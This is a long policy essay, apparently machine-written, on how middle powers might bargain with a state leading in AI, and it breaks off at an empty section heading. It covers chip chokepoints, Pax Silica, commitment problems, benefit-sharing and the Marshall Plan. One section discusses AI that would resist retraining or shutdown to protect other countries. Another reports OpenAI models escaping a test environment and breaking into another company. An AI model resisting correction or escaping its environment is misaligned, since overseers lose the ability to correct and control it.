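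Japanese companies make roughly nine tenths of the most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, and about half of all silicon wafers. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tried to use this position by tightening controls on three chipmaking chemicals it sold to South Korea. Japan gained little from the controls and gave its customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Within about two years, Korean companies had found other sources for much of their hydrogen fluoride, but they still bought most of their advanced photoresist from Japan.

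### Land, money and military help

Data centres need land and a lot of electricity, and allies can offer both. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Building abroad would also protect AI companies against a political backlash at home. But no single country controls the supply of sites, because a site in Norway competes with sites in Canada, the Gulf and Texas.

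American technology companies need foreign customers as well. Alphabet and Microsoft each earn about half their revenue outside the United States. Foreign investors also lend to the US government, and Japan alone holds more than $1 trillion of its debt. The leader would struggle to replace that many rich customers and lenders quickly. It might eventually need them less if automated industry grew by reinvesting its own output.

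Location matters more for military help. Okinawa, where the United States has large bases, is about 650 km from Taipei, while the American island of Guam is more than four times as far. Britain and Australia host radar and satellite ground stations that are useful partly because of where they are. AI can translate intercepted messages and search satellite images, which would reduce the need for allied analysts but not for allied agents inside foreign governments. Once factories had produced enough autonomous weapons, these could replace many allied troops.

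Allies also make American policies work and seem legitimate. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over much of the business. The United States therefore needed the cooperation of both governments, which agreed to similar controls in 2023. Allies' votes in the United Nations and in technical standards bodies are even harder to replace, since other governments must cast them.

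The replacement times below are rough judgements that assume today's pace of engineering.

| What allies supply | Who controls it | Time to replace it | How much AI could speed this up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML and the Dutch government, with some US control | 10 years or more | A lot in design, less in precision manufacturing |
| Advanced chips | TSMC and the Taiwanese government | 5 to 10 years | Moderately, mainly through faster construction |
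| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and the South Korean government | 3 to 5 years | Moderately |
| Chipmaking materials | Japanese companies and government | 2 to 5 years, longer for the best photoresist | A lot, because much of the work is chemistry |
| Data-centre sites and power | Host governments and electricity companies | 1 to 3 years | Little where local opposition is the obstacle |
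| Markets and capital | Foreign customers, investors and governments | Many years | A lot if automated industry creates its own demand |
| Bases | Host governments | Often no equal site exists | Longer-range weapons reduce the need |
| Intelligence | Allied agencies | Many years for agents and listening posts | A lot in analysis, little in access |
| Troops | Allied governments | 5 years or more | Potentially a lot, through autonomous weapons |
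| Votes and legitimacy | Governments and their publics | No substitute | Little |

### How quickly leverage would fade

An embargo on new chips would leave every installed chip working, but it would still hurt quickly because American AI compute is growing so fast. If that compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, losing all new chips would leave the country with 40% of what it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16% after two. The actual loss would be smaller, since Intel and the Arizona plants would keep producing and American companies hold some spare chips. But even a loss on this scale might come too late to stop the leader if it could gain a decisive advantage within months using the chips it already had.

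Stockpiles and faster replacement together weaken a supplier's threat to cut off the leading state. Suppose losing the supplier would cost the leader $400 billion a year until it found a replacement. If that took five years and the leader had no stockpile, it would lose $2 trillion. If AI cut the replacement time to two years and the leader had stored a year's supply, it would lose $400 billion. With the same stockpile and a replacement time of one year, it would lose almost nothing, even if it had been buying everything from that supplier.

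Leicht is more hopeful about industrial bottlenecks, such as testing new drugs and building the plants to make them. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work, and he sees this expertise as a long-term asset if they connect it closely to the American AI industry. New bottlenecks could appear as old ones disappear. Whether they last depends on how soon robots can build and run factories anywhere.

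### Pax Silica

The United States has organised many of these suppliers into a group called Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to make its members less dependent on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August there were 25. Another 10 or so countries have signed only a looser statement on AI opportunities, which has 35 signatories in all. Taiwan, the most important chipmaker in the chain, takes part but is formally outside the group because it has not signed the main declaration.

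The Pax Silica declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is not binding. Signatories support cooperation on protecting sensitive technologies, which helps Washington enforce its export controls. In return, they get a promise that members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The text has no deadline, minimum level of access, or process for settling disputes.

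Six months later, the American order to suspend access to Anthropic's models applied to Pax Silica's founding members like everyone else. On 25 June, while both models were still switched off, the State Department announced that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined the initiative (*State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, Jewish Insider, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the official who designed the initiative, defended the restrictions as a brief measure to protect infrastructure (*Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*, Seth, 2026).

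The new European members could have asked for guaranteed access as a condition of joining, but they may have seen little point, since refusing to sign would not have stopped any chips from reaching the United States. Membership does offer some practical benefits. At the June summit, Helberg announced $50 million for an application to speed up shipments of AI goods, as well as training programmes and a joint minerals zone in Kazakhstan.

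The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers describe Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The club could protect middle powers if they used it to agree on terms for supplying the United States. So far it has mainly coordinated them around American aims. If it also helps the United States find second suppliers, each member will have less to bargain with, though the group will be less vulnerable to China.

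The initiative has also raised questions about control of territory. In May, the head of a Philippine development agency said the United States had asked that American law apply in a planned industrial zone. The Philippine government refused. Helberg denied seeking diplomatic immunity for Americans there and said he wanted only legal certainty for investors.

### Davidson's plan to trade supplies for access

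In his 2026 plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, Davidson argues that they should help the United States compete with China and insist on guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. He thinks they have something to offer because it is unclear which superpower will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial expansion that followed. In the first stage, middle powers would try to keep as much economic and military power as possible while AI improves rapidly. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson doesn't advise them to build their own frontier models, because catching up looks too hard.

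He suggests several ways to make access worth granting. Middle powers could build secure data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed use of their models. They could adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would cost those companies a lot of revenue. They could also support American foreign policy, or invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for promises of access. Buying existing shares would not be enough, because the money goes to the previous shareholders and the company has no reason to promise anything. A government would need to offer the company new capital on negotiated terms.

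All of this gives Washington reasons to cooperate, but it could still refuse. Davidson therefore wants middle powers to have a credible option of turning to China, the only other source of frontier AI. Ultimately, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. He admits that governments today would not come close to considering this, but expects that to change as they realise what powerful AI means for their security. Much later, middle powers might also demand the ability to disable or destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

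Leicht favours a narrower bargain with AI companies instead of the US government. A company would promise that any model it sold in the American market would also be available in the country hosting its data centre. If the US government later considered restricting foreign sales, the contract would give the company a reason to lobby against the restriction. He prefers this partly because the US government can bring unrelated disputes into its deals. After Britain and the United States agreed a technology partnership, American negotiators brought up food safety standards, and OpenAI pulled back from its planned British data centre.

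Leicht's bargain would cover ordinary commercial models. He thinks access to the most dangerous ones would also require shared security standards, including checks on companies' ties to China. This is a problem for Davidson's plan, because steps that make a turn to China credible could also make a country look less trustworthy. In the same interview, Tom Reed mentioned a report in *Wired* that the June restrictions were partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials said had links to China.

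### Would the threat to turn to China work?

American retaliation could be severe. TSMC earns roughly three quarters of its revenue from North American customers, and it uses American software and equipment that Washington could withhold. Suppose a complete halt to the chip trade would cost Taiwan 20% of its output and the United States 3%, while granting equal access to AI models would cost the United States only 0.1%. Washington would still do better to give way, provided it believed the threat, even though a halt would hurt Taiwan more. Small demands are therefore easier to enforce than large ones. A supplier could also make smaller threats, such as giving American orders lower priority.

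The allies' dependence on American military protection makes their threat harder to believe. Taiwan would be threatening to arm the government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces to deter China and North Korea. The Netherlands has more freedom, since China does not threaten to invade it, but it depends on NATO to deter Russia. Allies can reply that the United States protects them partly for its own sake. If the United States abandoned Taiwan, China might seize the plants that make American AI chips, or destroy them in the attempt.

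Glenn Snyder's *Alliance Politics* (1997) helps explain this disagreement. Snyder argues that a state has more bargaining power when it depends less on its ally and is less firmly committed to it. States fear abandonment, when an ally fails to help them, and entrapment, when an ally drags them into a war over interests they don't share. Reducing one risk often increases the other. If South Korea joined every American measure against China, it might be safer from abandonment but more likely to end up in a war over Taiwan. If it kept good relations with both superpowers, it would be less exposed to such a war but could expect less American help.

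Aligning with China also has drawbacks. Chinese models are somewhat behind American ones, and Chinese companies have much less compute to share. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States will have between 3 and 17 times as much compute as Chinese companies can use in 2030, depending on American controls and China's chip production. A middle power that switched sides would probably get worse AI and might be just as dependent. AI Frontiers points out that such a country could regret the choice if frontier models later became essential to its security. Many governments and voters would also object to strengthening an authoritarian state.

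Davidson's supporters could answer that the force of the threat depends on how much carrying it out would hurt the United States, as well as on how much the ally would gain. Rhodium's wide range suggests that access to chips could make a large difference to China, and Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips would help it far more than anything it can buy now. The threat is therefore frightening but not necessarily credible, because Washington would know that a government expecting to be worse off under Chinese influence had good reason to back down.

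A partial turn to China is more credible than a full one. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists using AI from several countries as one of four strategies. An ally could run Chinese open-weight models for less sensitive work, or stop helping to enforce some American controls, without changing sides. These steps would give it less leverage than Davidson wants, but it could bear the consequences of taking them.

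Middle powers would also need to agree on what they wanted. Any one of the main chip suppliers could halt AI chip production by itself, because the others can't make finished chips without it. But that would also hurt its fellow allies, and the United States could single it out for retaliation. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made one modest demand together, the United States would find it harder to punish or buy off any of them.

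### Would a dominant state still want allies?

During a close race, losing an ally could help the rival win. Once one state has a decisive advantage, no rival is left for the ally to help. By then, automated factories might make the leader's chips and weapons, and its economy might be large enough not to need foreign customers. Davidson worries that a United States with superintelligence could dominate without its allies' support and end its agreements with them. On this view, allies have leverage only until the leader has replaced what they supply.

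The main replies are that a dominant state would still benefit from legitimacy and access to territory, would want to avoid uniting other states against it, and might keep its allies because its citizens value them. Alliance theory supports some better than others.

Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually join forces against whichever state threatens them most, which is not always the strongest. They judge the threat by a state's total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. The leading state can therefore discourage opposition by treating others well. This gives it a strong reason for restraint in a close race, when Europe or Japan could still help China, but a much weaker one after a decisive advantage, because by definition no coalition could then resist it. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2009), Walt argues that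 a single superpower already needs allies less and can choose partners for each task. After gaining a decisive advantage, the leading state would still fear a coalition only if it were unsure how decisive that advantage was.

John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them or build institutions that limit its own power. Building such institutions leaves it less free to act, but makes other states more willing to accept its leadership. It then spends less on enforcement and can keep its favourable position after its superiority fades. Ikenberry uses this argument to explain why the United States kept its allies after 1945 and bound itself to them.

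A decisive AI advantage could weaken both parts of Ikenberry's argument. Automated surveillance and weapons might make obedience easy to enforce, so the leader would gain less by winning consent. A leader whose advantage kept growing would also have little need to prepare for decline, but it can't be certain that the growth will continue. If its rivals might copy its AI in ten years, institutions built while it was strong could still protect it later. The argument for self-restraint is therefore much stronger if the lead is decisive but temporary.

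Territory gives the leader a reason to deal with other countries, but not necessarily to treat them as allies. A dominant state might still want a radar station in northern England or lithium from Chile. It could pay for them, or demand them from a government too weak to refuse. Bases that once gave the host country influence might then become a reason for the leader to control the host's politics.

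American voters might oppose mistreating Canada or Britain even if neither country were useful to the United States, and treating them well would cost very little. If the United States produced 99% of world output, giving away 1% of its output would nearly double everyone else's income. This protection depends on voters still being able to influence their government, so Davidson expects middle powers to have a strong interest in keeping the United States democratic.

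A decisive lead may reduce the leading state's need for legitimacy without ending it. The leader will find it easier to get other countries to follow its rules on dangerous AI if they helped write them. If it could detect and stop every violation itself, it would no longer need their consent, though it might still prefer to have it. Allies may therefore still take part in discussions after the race but no longer be able to insist on anything.

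How long the race lasts matters for the same reason. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether self-improving AI would quickly produce a decisive lead or change the balance gradually. In a gradual transition, middle powers might lose leverage in chemicals before they lost it in chip production, and they could renegotiate along the way. A sudden breakthrough could leave them with formal alliances but almost nothing they could withhold from the leading state. Davidson advises middle powers to start bargaining early. In the second stage of his plan, superintelligence would refuse to help subdue them.

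## Whether promises to share the gains from AI can be believed

Bargaining early helps middle powers only if the leading state keeps its side of the deal after it stops needing them. During a close race, the leader might promise money, access to its models or protection from attack, and mean it. But by the time it has to deliver, it may have a reason to break the promise and enough power to get away with it. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem.

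### Why a sincere promise can fail

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains how two states can go to war even though both would prefer a deal. No authority above them can enforce agreements, so a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't use its new strength to demand more. The other state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later, to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger.

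Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war because the rising state can't be trusted to keep a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 40% to 80%. If the other state fights now, it can expect 60% of what is left, or 48% of the original total. If it waits, the rising state could expect 64% from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves the other state at most 36%, so it fights now. Both would have done better with a permanent 50–50 split, but the rising state would abandon it as soon as it could get 64%.

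If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the deal breaks down when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. With d at 0.2, the chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points.

Middle powers are very unlikely to start a war with the United States, but the same reasoning applies to other costly steps they could take early, such as an embargo or sabotage. Slower change is less likely to lead to conflict, though the weaker side may not fare any better. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession shifts power only slightly and the states never fight. The rising state demands a little more each time, but never enough to provoke resistance.

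*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) applies similar reasoning within countries. Nineteenth-century elites could have tried to prevent revolution by paying the poor while keeping political power for themselves. But unrest came and went, and the poor had reason to expect the payments to stop when it died down. The vote gave them control over future taxes, which made the promise of redistribution believable. British taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

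In this model, elites can keep power and still make a believable promise if the poor are so well organised that revolution is a constant threat. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state. Middle powers would likewise need either a lasting ability to hurt the leader or a transfer of real power, such as shares and votes in an American AGI project.

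### When the leader no longer needs its suppliers

A leading state might earn $20 trillion a year from AI and promise 5% of this, or $1 trillion, to the countries that supply its chips. If it broke the promise, they would stop deliveries, which would cost it $3 trillion a year, so it would be $2 trillion a year better off keeping the promise. But if it later built enough chip plants at home to cut the cost of an embargo to $0.2 trillion a year, breaking the promise would save it $0.8 trillion a year, and it would no longer have a material reason to pay.

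The suppliers could still hold out for up to $0.2 trillion. But they should not value the original promise as if it would last forever. If the cost of an embargo halved every year, it would fall below $1 trillion after about 19 months.

The promise could fail even sooner if the leader doubted the suppliers' threat of an embargo. If it thought there was only a 30% chance that they would carry it out, its expected loss would be $0.9 trillion, already less than the cost of paying.

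### Money, access, technology and control

A promise is easier to believe if the leader cannot take back what it has already given. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The leader could also share control over how it uses its AI.

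| What the leader shares | Example | Can the leader take it back? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yearly payments from AI profits | Not past payments, but it can stop paying | Whatever it has saved or invested |
| Access | Use of a frontier model over the internet | Yes, within hours | Only the work it has already done |
| Technology | Model parameters, chips or training methods | Rarely, though it can withhold updates | A working system that gradually falls behind |
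| Control | A veto over some uses of AI | Yes, if it can safely ignore the veto | Nothing, unless it can enforce the veto |

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. He counts model parameters, offensive military technology and vetoes as power-sharing. For benefit-sharing, he suggests the United States could offer models one to three generations old, monitor their use and keep the ability to cut off access. These limits would protect the American lead and keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they would also leave the recipient with very little if the United States decided to stop sharing.

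Much of the work on benefit-sharing is about a different group of countries. Dennis and colleagues focus on low- and middle-income countries, which they define as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. That definition excludes Germany, Japan and South Korea, although they could lose a great deal to a dominant AI power. Arguments about global poverty don't apply to these countries, so they would have to rely on the leader's strategic interests.

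### What companies and governments have promised

The best-known pledge is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promises to use any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all" and says its main duty is to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter sets no amount to share and mentions no rights for other countries.

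OpenAI once made a more concrete commitment. It capped investors' returns and said profits above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. The cap would have mattered most if the company became enormously profitable. OpenAI dropped it in October 2025, when it restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a large shareholding, which it can use to fund its work sooner than if it had to wait for profits above the cap.

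The Foundation's assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year and has approved grants worth $1 billion, or 0.6% of those assets, over the past eight months. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, points out that American law would require a private foundation to spend 5%. The comparison is a little harsh, since the Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

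Foreign governments have no obvious way to enforce OpenAI's mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring after securing 20 concessions, which they can enforce. Under one of these, the Foundation holds its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. The Foundation's board can appoint and remove the company's directors, but *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board.

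In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wants everyone to have access to powerful AI, but leaves it to governments to consider "new economic models" for spreading the wealth. He says OpenAI may change its principles as it learns more, and promises to be open about when and why it does. OpenAI has separately proposed that several AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, which would share some of the gains, but only with Americans.

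Google DeepMind and Anthropic make similar general pledges. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and Anthropic's legal commitment to humanity's "long-term benefit". Even if these companies are sincere, their governments can overrule them, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026.

*The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is a more precise proposal. It suggests that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. A pledge is easier to obtain while such profits are still hypothetical and the promise costs almost nothing. But early agreement doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a company will have the most reason to escape the clause once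 the money arrives. OpenAI dropped its cap, a similar promise, before it had redirected any windfall.

Governments have been no more specific. Pax Silica's members have only agreed to "endeavor" to provide access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that participants in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, discussed the widening AI gap between countries. The Dialogue could not require the United States or China to share anything.

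Existing programmes to share AI's benefits are very small. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. They also mention that in 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI development in Africa. According to Tech Policy Press, benefit-sharing is increasingly part of the competition for influence between the United States and China, and fairness has little effect on decisions. If so, offers to share benefits may shrink once one country has won that competition.

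### Treaties, domestic law and reputation

A treaty could state how much the leader owes, give inspectors access to data centres and commit all the recipients to respond together if the leader cheats. But the leader could still withdraw, as the United States did from a treaty on missiles in 2019 and one on military overflights in 2020.

Justen suggests that the parties might put valuable assets in escrow with a neutral third party, and anyone who broke the agreement would lose their share. If the leader in the earlier example had deposited $5 trillion, breaking its promise would save it $0.8 trillion a year, so it would recover the lost deposit in a little over six years. The country holding the deposit would also have to be able to refuse if the leader demanded it back.

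Justen concedes that such tools may stop working when one state nears a decisive advantage, because that state could then break almost any agreement with few consequences. If other countries expect this to happen, that is enough for them to refuse a deal that would have helped everyone, and Justen does not offer a solution.

Domestic law might make it harder for the leading state to break its promise. If Congress wrote a payment to allies into law, a president could not openly cancel it alone, and American companies that benefited from the arrangement would lobby to keep it. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and Powell cites the fact that one Congress cannot bind another as an example of a commitment problem. Citizens of allied countries also can't vote in American elections, so they could not punish politicians who cut their benefits, as the newly enfranchised voters in Acemoglu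 and Robinson's account could.

A state that breaks promises usually finds it harder to make new deals. Justen notes, for example, that if the United States backed away from its NATO guarantees, other countries would trust its later promises less. He recommends starting with small, reversible steps so that each side can build a track record.

However, reputation only works if the leader expects to need other countries' trust again. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a gunfight. They can't learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead. A middle power that lost its independence would be in a similar position. Like Ikenberry's argument for self-restraint, reputation therefore works much better if the leader expects its advantage to be temporary.

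### Data centres on allied soil

If American companies ran many of their data centres in allied countries, the hosts could cut the power if Washington broke its promise to share the gains from AI. They could also seize the chips and use them to run open-weight models. But the companies could delete their models remotely, and they would probably keep their most sensitive work at home.

Losing some of its data centres would also set the leader back only briefly. Suppose a fifth of its compute were abroad and the hosts seized all of it. If its compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, it would make up the loss in about three months. A delay that long might deter a leader in a tight race with China, but probably not one that was years ahead. The threat would be stronger if allies hosted most of the leader's compute, which is one reason Washington would be unlikely to allow it.

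### The power to disable the leader's data centres

A stronger safeguard would let allies shut down data centres inside the leading state. Davidson includes this in his plan for Forethought and credits the idea to AI Futures Project. He also mentions a variant in which the leader puts its data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

Allies' right to shut down the leader's data centres would be like the constant threat of revolution in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because it would still exist after the chip embargo stopped working. Suppose breaking the promise would save the leader $0.8 trillion a year, but losing its data centres would cost it $10 trillion. The leader would do better to keep its promise if it thought there was more than an 8% chance that allies would shut them down.

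A leader might accept an allied shutdown right while it still needed its allies' chips or feared that they would sabotage its AI project. Fearon observes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its new strength if this keeps others from attacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures are meant to make the threat of sabotage more stable between superpowers, but they would also make an allied shutdown right easier to use. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, and seeing more of what happens inside would help allies judge whether the leader was breaking the agreement.

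A power this drastic, like a nuclear threat, would be hard to use over a small breach, such as a new model arriving a month late. A remote switch that turned off 5% of the chips at once would be a more believable response. But hackers might take control of it, and it would be as open to abuse as off-switches run by an international body.

The leader could also secretly disable the switches or use its AI to develop better defences against missiles. Allies would have to install and test the system before the leader was far ahead, then keep inspecting it. Even then, shutdown rights would protect them only while their own technology could detect cheating.

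### AI trained to refuse to subjugate other states

The second stage of Davidson's plan applies if the United States is heading for complete dominance despite middle powers' efforts to keep their leverage. They would first ask it to pause or slow AI development. Davidson thinks it might refuse, since a pause would mean giving up a great deal if the risk of losing control of the AI seemed low. Even if it agreed, a pause would only postpone the problem. Middle powers should therefore also demand that American superintelligence refuse to help crush them.

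At a minimum, the AI would never attack these countries or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty, though it could still help the American economy outgrow theirs. A more ambitious version would also have the AI make sure they kept equal access to frontier models. The difference matters because the minimum version might not have prevented the suspension of access in June 2026.

Davidson himself raises the main objection. A president who wanted to subdue Britain could order engineers to retrain the AI, or to switch it off and build a more obedient one. Congress could change the law, or the armed forces could destroy the data centres running the AI. The AI could bind the United States completely only if it could defeat all these attempts, which would require the country to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. Many Americans would consider that insane.

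Verification would be just as difficult. Inspectors might examine how a company trained its AI, but this wouldn't tell them whether people and other AI systems could later overpower that AI. Davidson compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war. Even developers already struggle to keep track of what their systems do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

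The plan also conflicts with a common safety precaution. Developers generally want to be able to correct or switch off an AI that behaves badly, but an AI that accepted every correction could not protect other countries from its owner. If it resisted correction and its training had gone wrong, it could endanger everyone, including the countries it was supposed to protect.

A weaker version would be more realistic. If the AI refused an order to attack an ally, the government would need time and skilled people to retrain it, and some of them might object or warn the public. This would not guarantee the ally's safety, but it would delay an attack and perhaps give the ally some notice. Davidson has also suggested limiting the commitment to about two years. This might cover a period when AI was improving very quickly through better software alone, after which the leader would again need more chips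 and so depend on its suppliers.

He thinks the most likely path is a gradual one, in which the United States relies more and more on AI that would refuse such orders, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to take back control. Middle powers could start by asking to see the rules that govern the AI systems the US government uses, and arguing that military AI should obey international law. Neither step would bind a determined president, but both are possible now, while the United States still needs its allies.

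### Would the leader share anyway?

Optimists argue that a very rich leader would have little reason to break its promise. In the earlier example, it would pay out $1 trillion of its $20 trillion in gains. If its gains later grew to $200 trillion, the same payment would be only 0.5% of them. Davidson adds that the United States could become as rich as it liked and protect its security without controlling other countries, so it would give up little by promising to leave them alone. People in those countries could be free and very rich by today's standards, even if their countries fell far behind.

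This is a good reason to think sharing could happen, because a leading state with even a little goodwill might be willing to pay for it. It doesn't show that the state would have that goodwill, or keep it after a change of government. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but on average they have given about half that. Acemoglu and Robinson consider whether elites extended the vote because their values had changed, and conclude that fear of revolution mattered more in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

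Even if sharing costs little, it is also unclear who would decide how much to share and on what conditions. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to pressure weaker ones. For example, a government that received a tenth of its country's income from Washington would have to consider the risk to next year's payment before voting against the United States at the UN.

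## The Marshall Plan and postwar American power as a precedent

The most encouraging evidence that a dominant state might share its gains comes from the years after 1945. The United States came out of the Second World War richer than it went in, while much of Europe was in ruins, and until 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. It then spent a good deal of money helping its allies and a defeated enemy recover. A country far ahead in AI might treat its allies the same way.

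The United States did not have a decisive advantage after the war. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948 and could not make the Soviet army leave Eastern Europe. The precedent therefore shows how a very strong state treated its allies while it still had a dangerous rival.

### What the United States gave

George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, proposed the aid in a speech at Harvard in June 1947, and payments began in April 1948. The programme ended in late 1951 or June 1952, depending on whether one counts the months after a new agency took it over. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) puts the total at about $13.3 billion for 16 countries, or $143 billion in 2017 prices.

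*The Marshall Plan* (Crafts 2011) puts the cost of the aid to the United States at a little over 1% of its output a year, and its value to the recipients at about 2% of their output a year. UCLA's *Infrastructure, Development and the Marshall Plan* puts the cost at 5% of American GDP because it adds up all the years. One per cent of American output today would be roughly $300 billion a year. Four years of that would be about $1.2 trillion, more than twice the $500 billion for which Leicht thinks US allies could build a frontier model.

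| Recipient | Aid, April 1948 to June 1952 | Yearly aid as a share of GDP, 1948–1951 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.2 billion | 1.8% |
| France | $2.7 billion | 2.2% |
| Italy | $1.5 billion | 2.3% |
| West Germany | $1.4 billion | 1.5% |
| Netherlands | $1.1 billion | 4.0% |
| Austria | $0.7 billion | 5.7% |
| Sweden | $0.1 billion | 0.4% |

More than 90% of the aid was grants, and most of it reached Europe as goods. A French company that wanted American tractors paid for them in francs, while the US government paid the manufacturer in dollars. The francs went into a "counterpart fund", which the French government could spend on power stations or railways if American officials approved. Europeans spent about 70% of the dollars in the United States, and the law required half of the goods to travel on American ships.

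Each government also signed a treaty promising to stabilise its currency, raise production, lower trade barriers and report on its economy. The United States made the recipients plan together and insisted, despite French resistance, that they trade normally with West Germany. In 1950 it withheld aid from Greece to force a change of policy. It had less power over its larger allies. Britain nationalised much of its industry without serious American opposition and used 97% of its counterpart funds to pay off government debt. In France and Italy, American officials wanted moderate governments to survive, so they could hardly withhold aid from them.

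### How much it helped

Industrial production in the recipient countries was 55% higher at the end of 1951 than in 1947, but the aid itself explains little of this. Crafts calculates an upper limit by assuming that the recipients invested all the aid, which would have raised investment by about 2% of GDP. Their machines and buildings were worth about twice their GDP, so this capital would have grown about one percentage point faster each year. Output usually rises by about a third as much as capital, so it would have grown 0.35 points faster a year. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan estimated the actual effect at 0.3 points, which would have made the recipients only about 1% richer by the end of 1951.

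Eichengreen and Bradford De Long accept that the plan's direct effect was small but still call it "History's Most Successful Adjustment Program". They argue that it mattered mainly because it changed policy. The aid made it less painful for governments to stop inflation and open their markets. It also helped them broker deals in which workers accepted modest wages and companies invested the profits. Crafts finds this plausible but hard to prove, since Sweden reached such deals without help from the plan, and Spain, which was left out, still opened up its trade in 1959.

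The strongest case that the Marshall Plan had a large effect rests on the European Payments Union, which the United States helped to set up in 1950 with $350 million. Most European currencies could not be freely exchanged, so a country that earned a surplus in trade with one neighbour could not use it to pay another. The union let its members settle their accounts as a group. By 1958, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. By one estimate, economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s, although Europe might have integrated without the union, but more slowly.

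More recent research compares individual companies and regions, mostly in Italy. After the Marshall Plan, the United States arranged for Italian managers to train at American companies and supplied other companies with modern machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded some companies, and *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019) compares them with those that took part. Companies that had sent managers did better for at least 15 years, while the gains from new machines levelled off. But Crafts cites a study of British industries that found training had no effect on productivity, partly because workers opposed the new methods and weak competition let inefficient companies survive.

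Delays could make aid worthless. *It's not about the money* (Martinez, 2024) finds that Italian companies gained most when they could change their orders and got the machines on time, while those that waited a long time for their funds did not benefit. For a middle power, promised AI access that arrives a year late could therefore be worth much less than its price suggests, while training for its engineers could be worth much more.

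### Why the United States was generous

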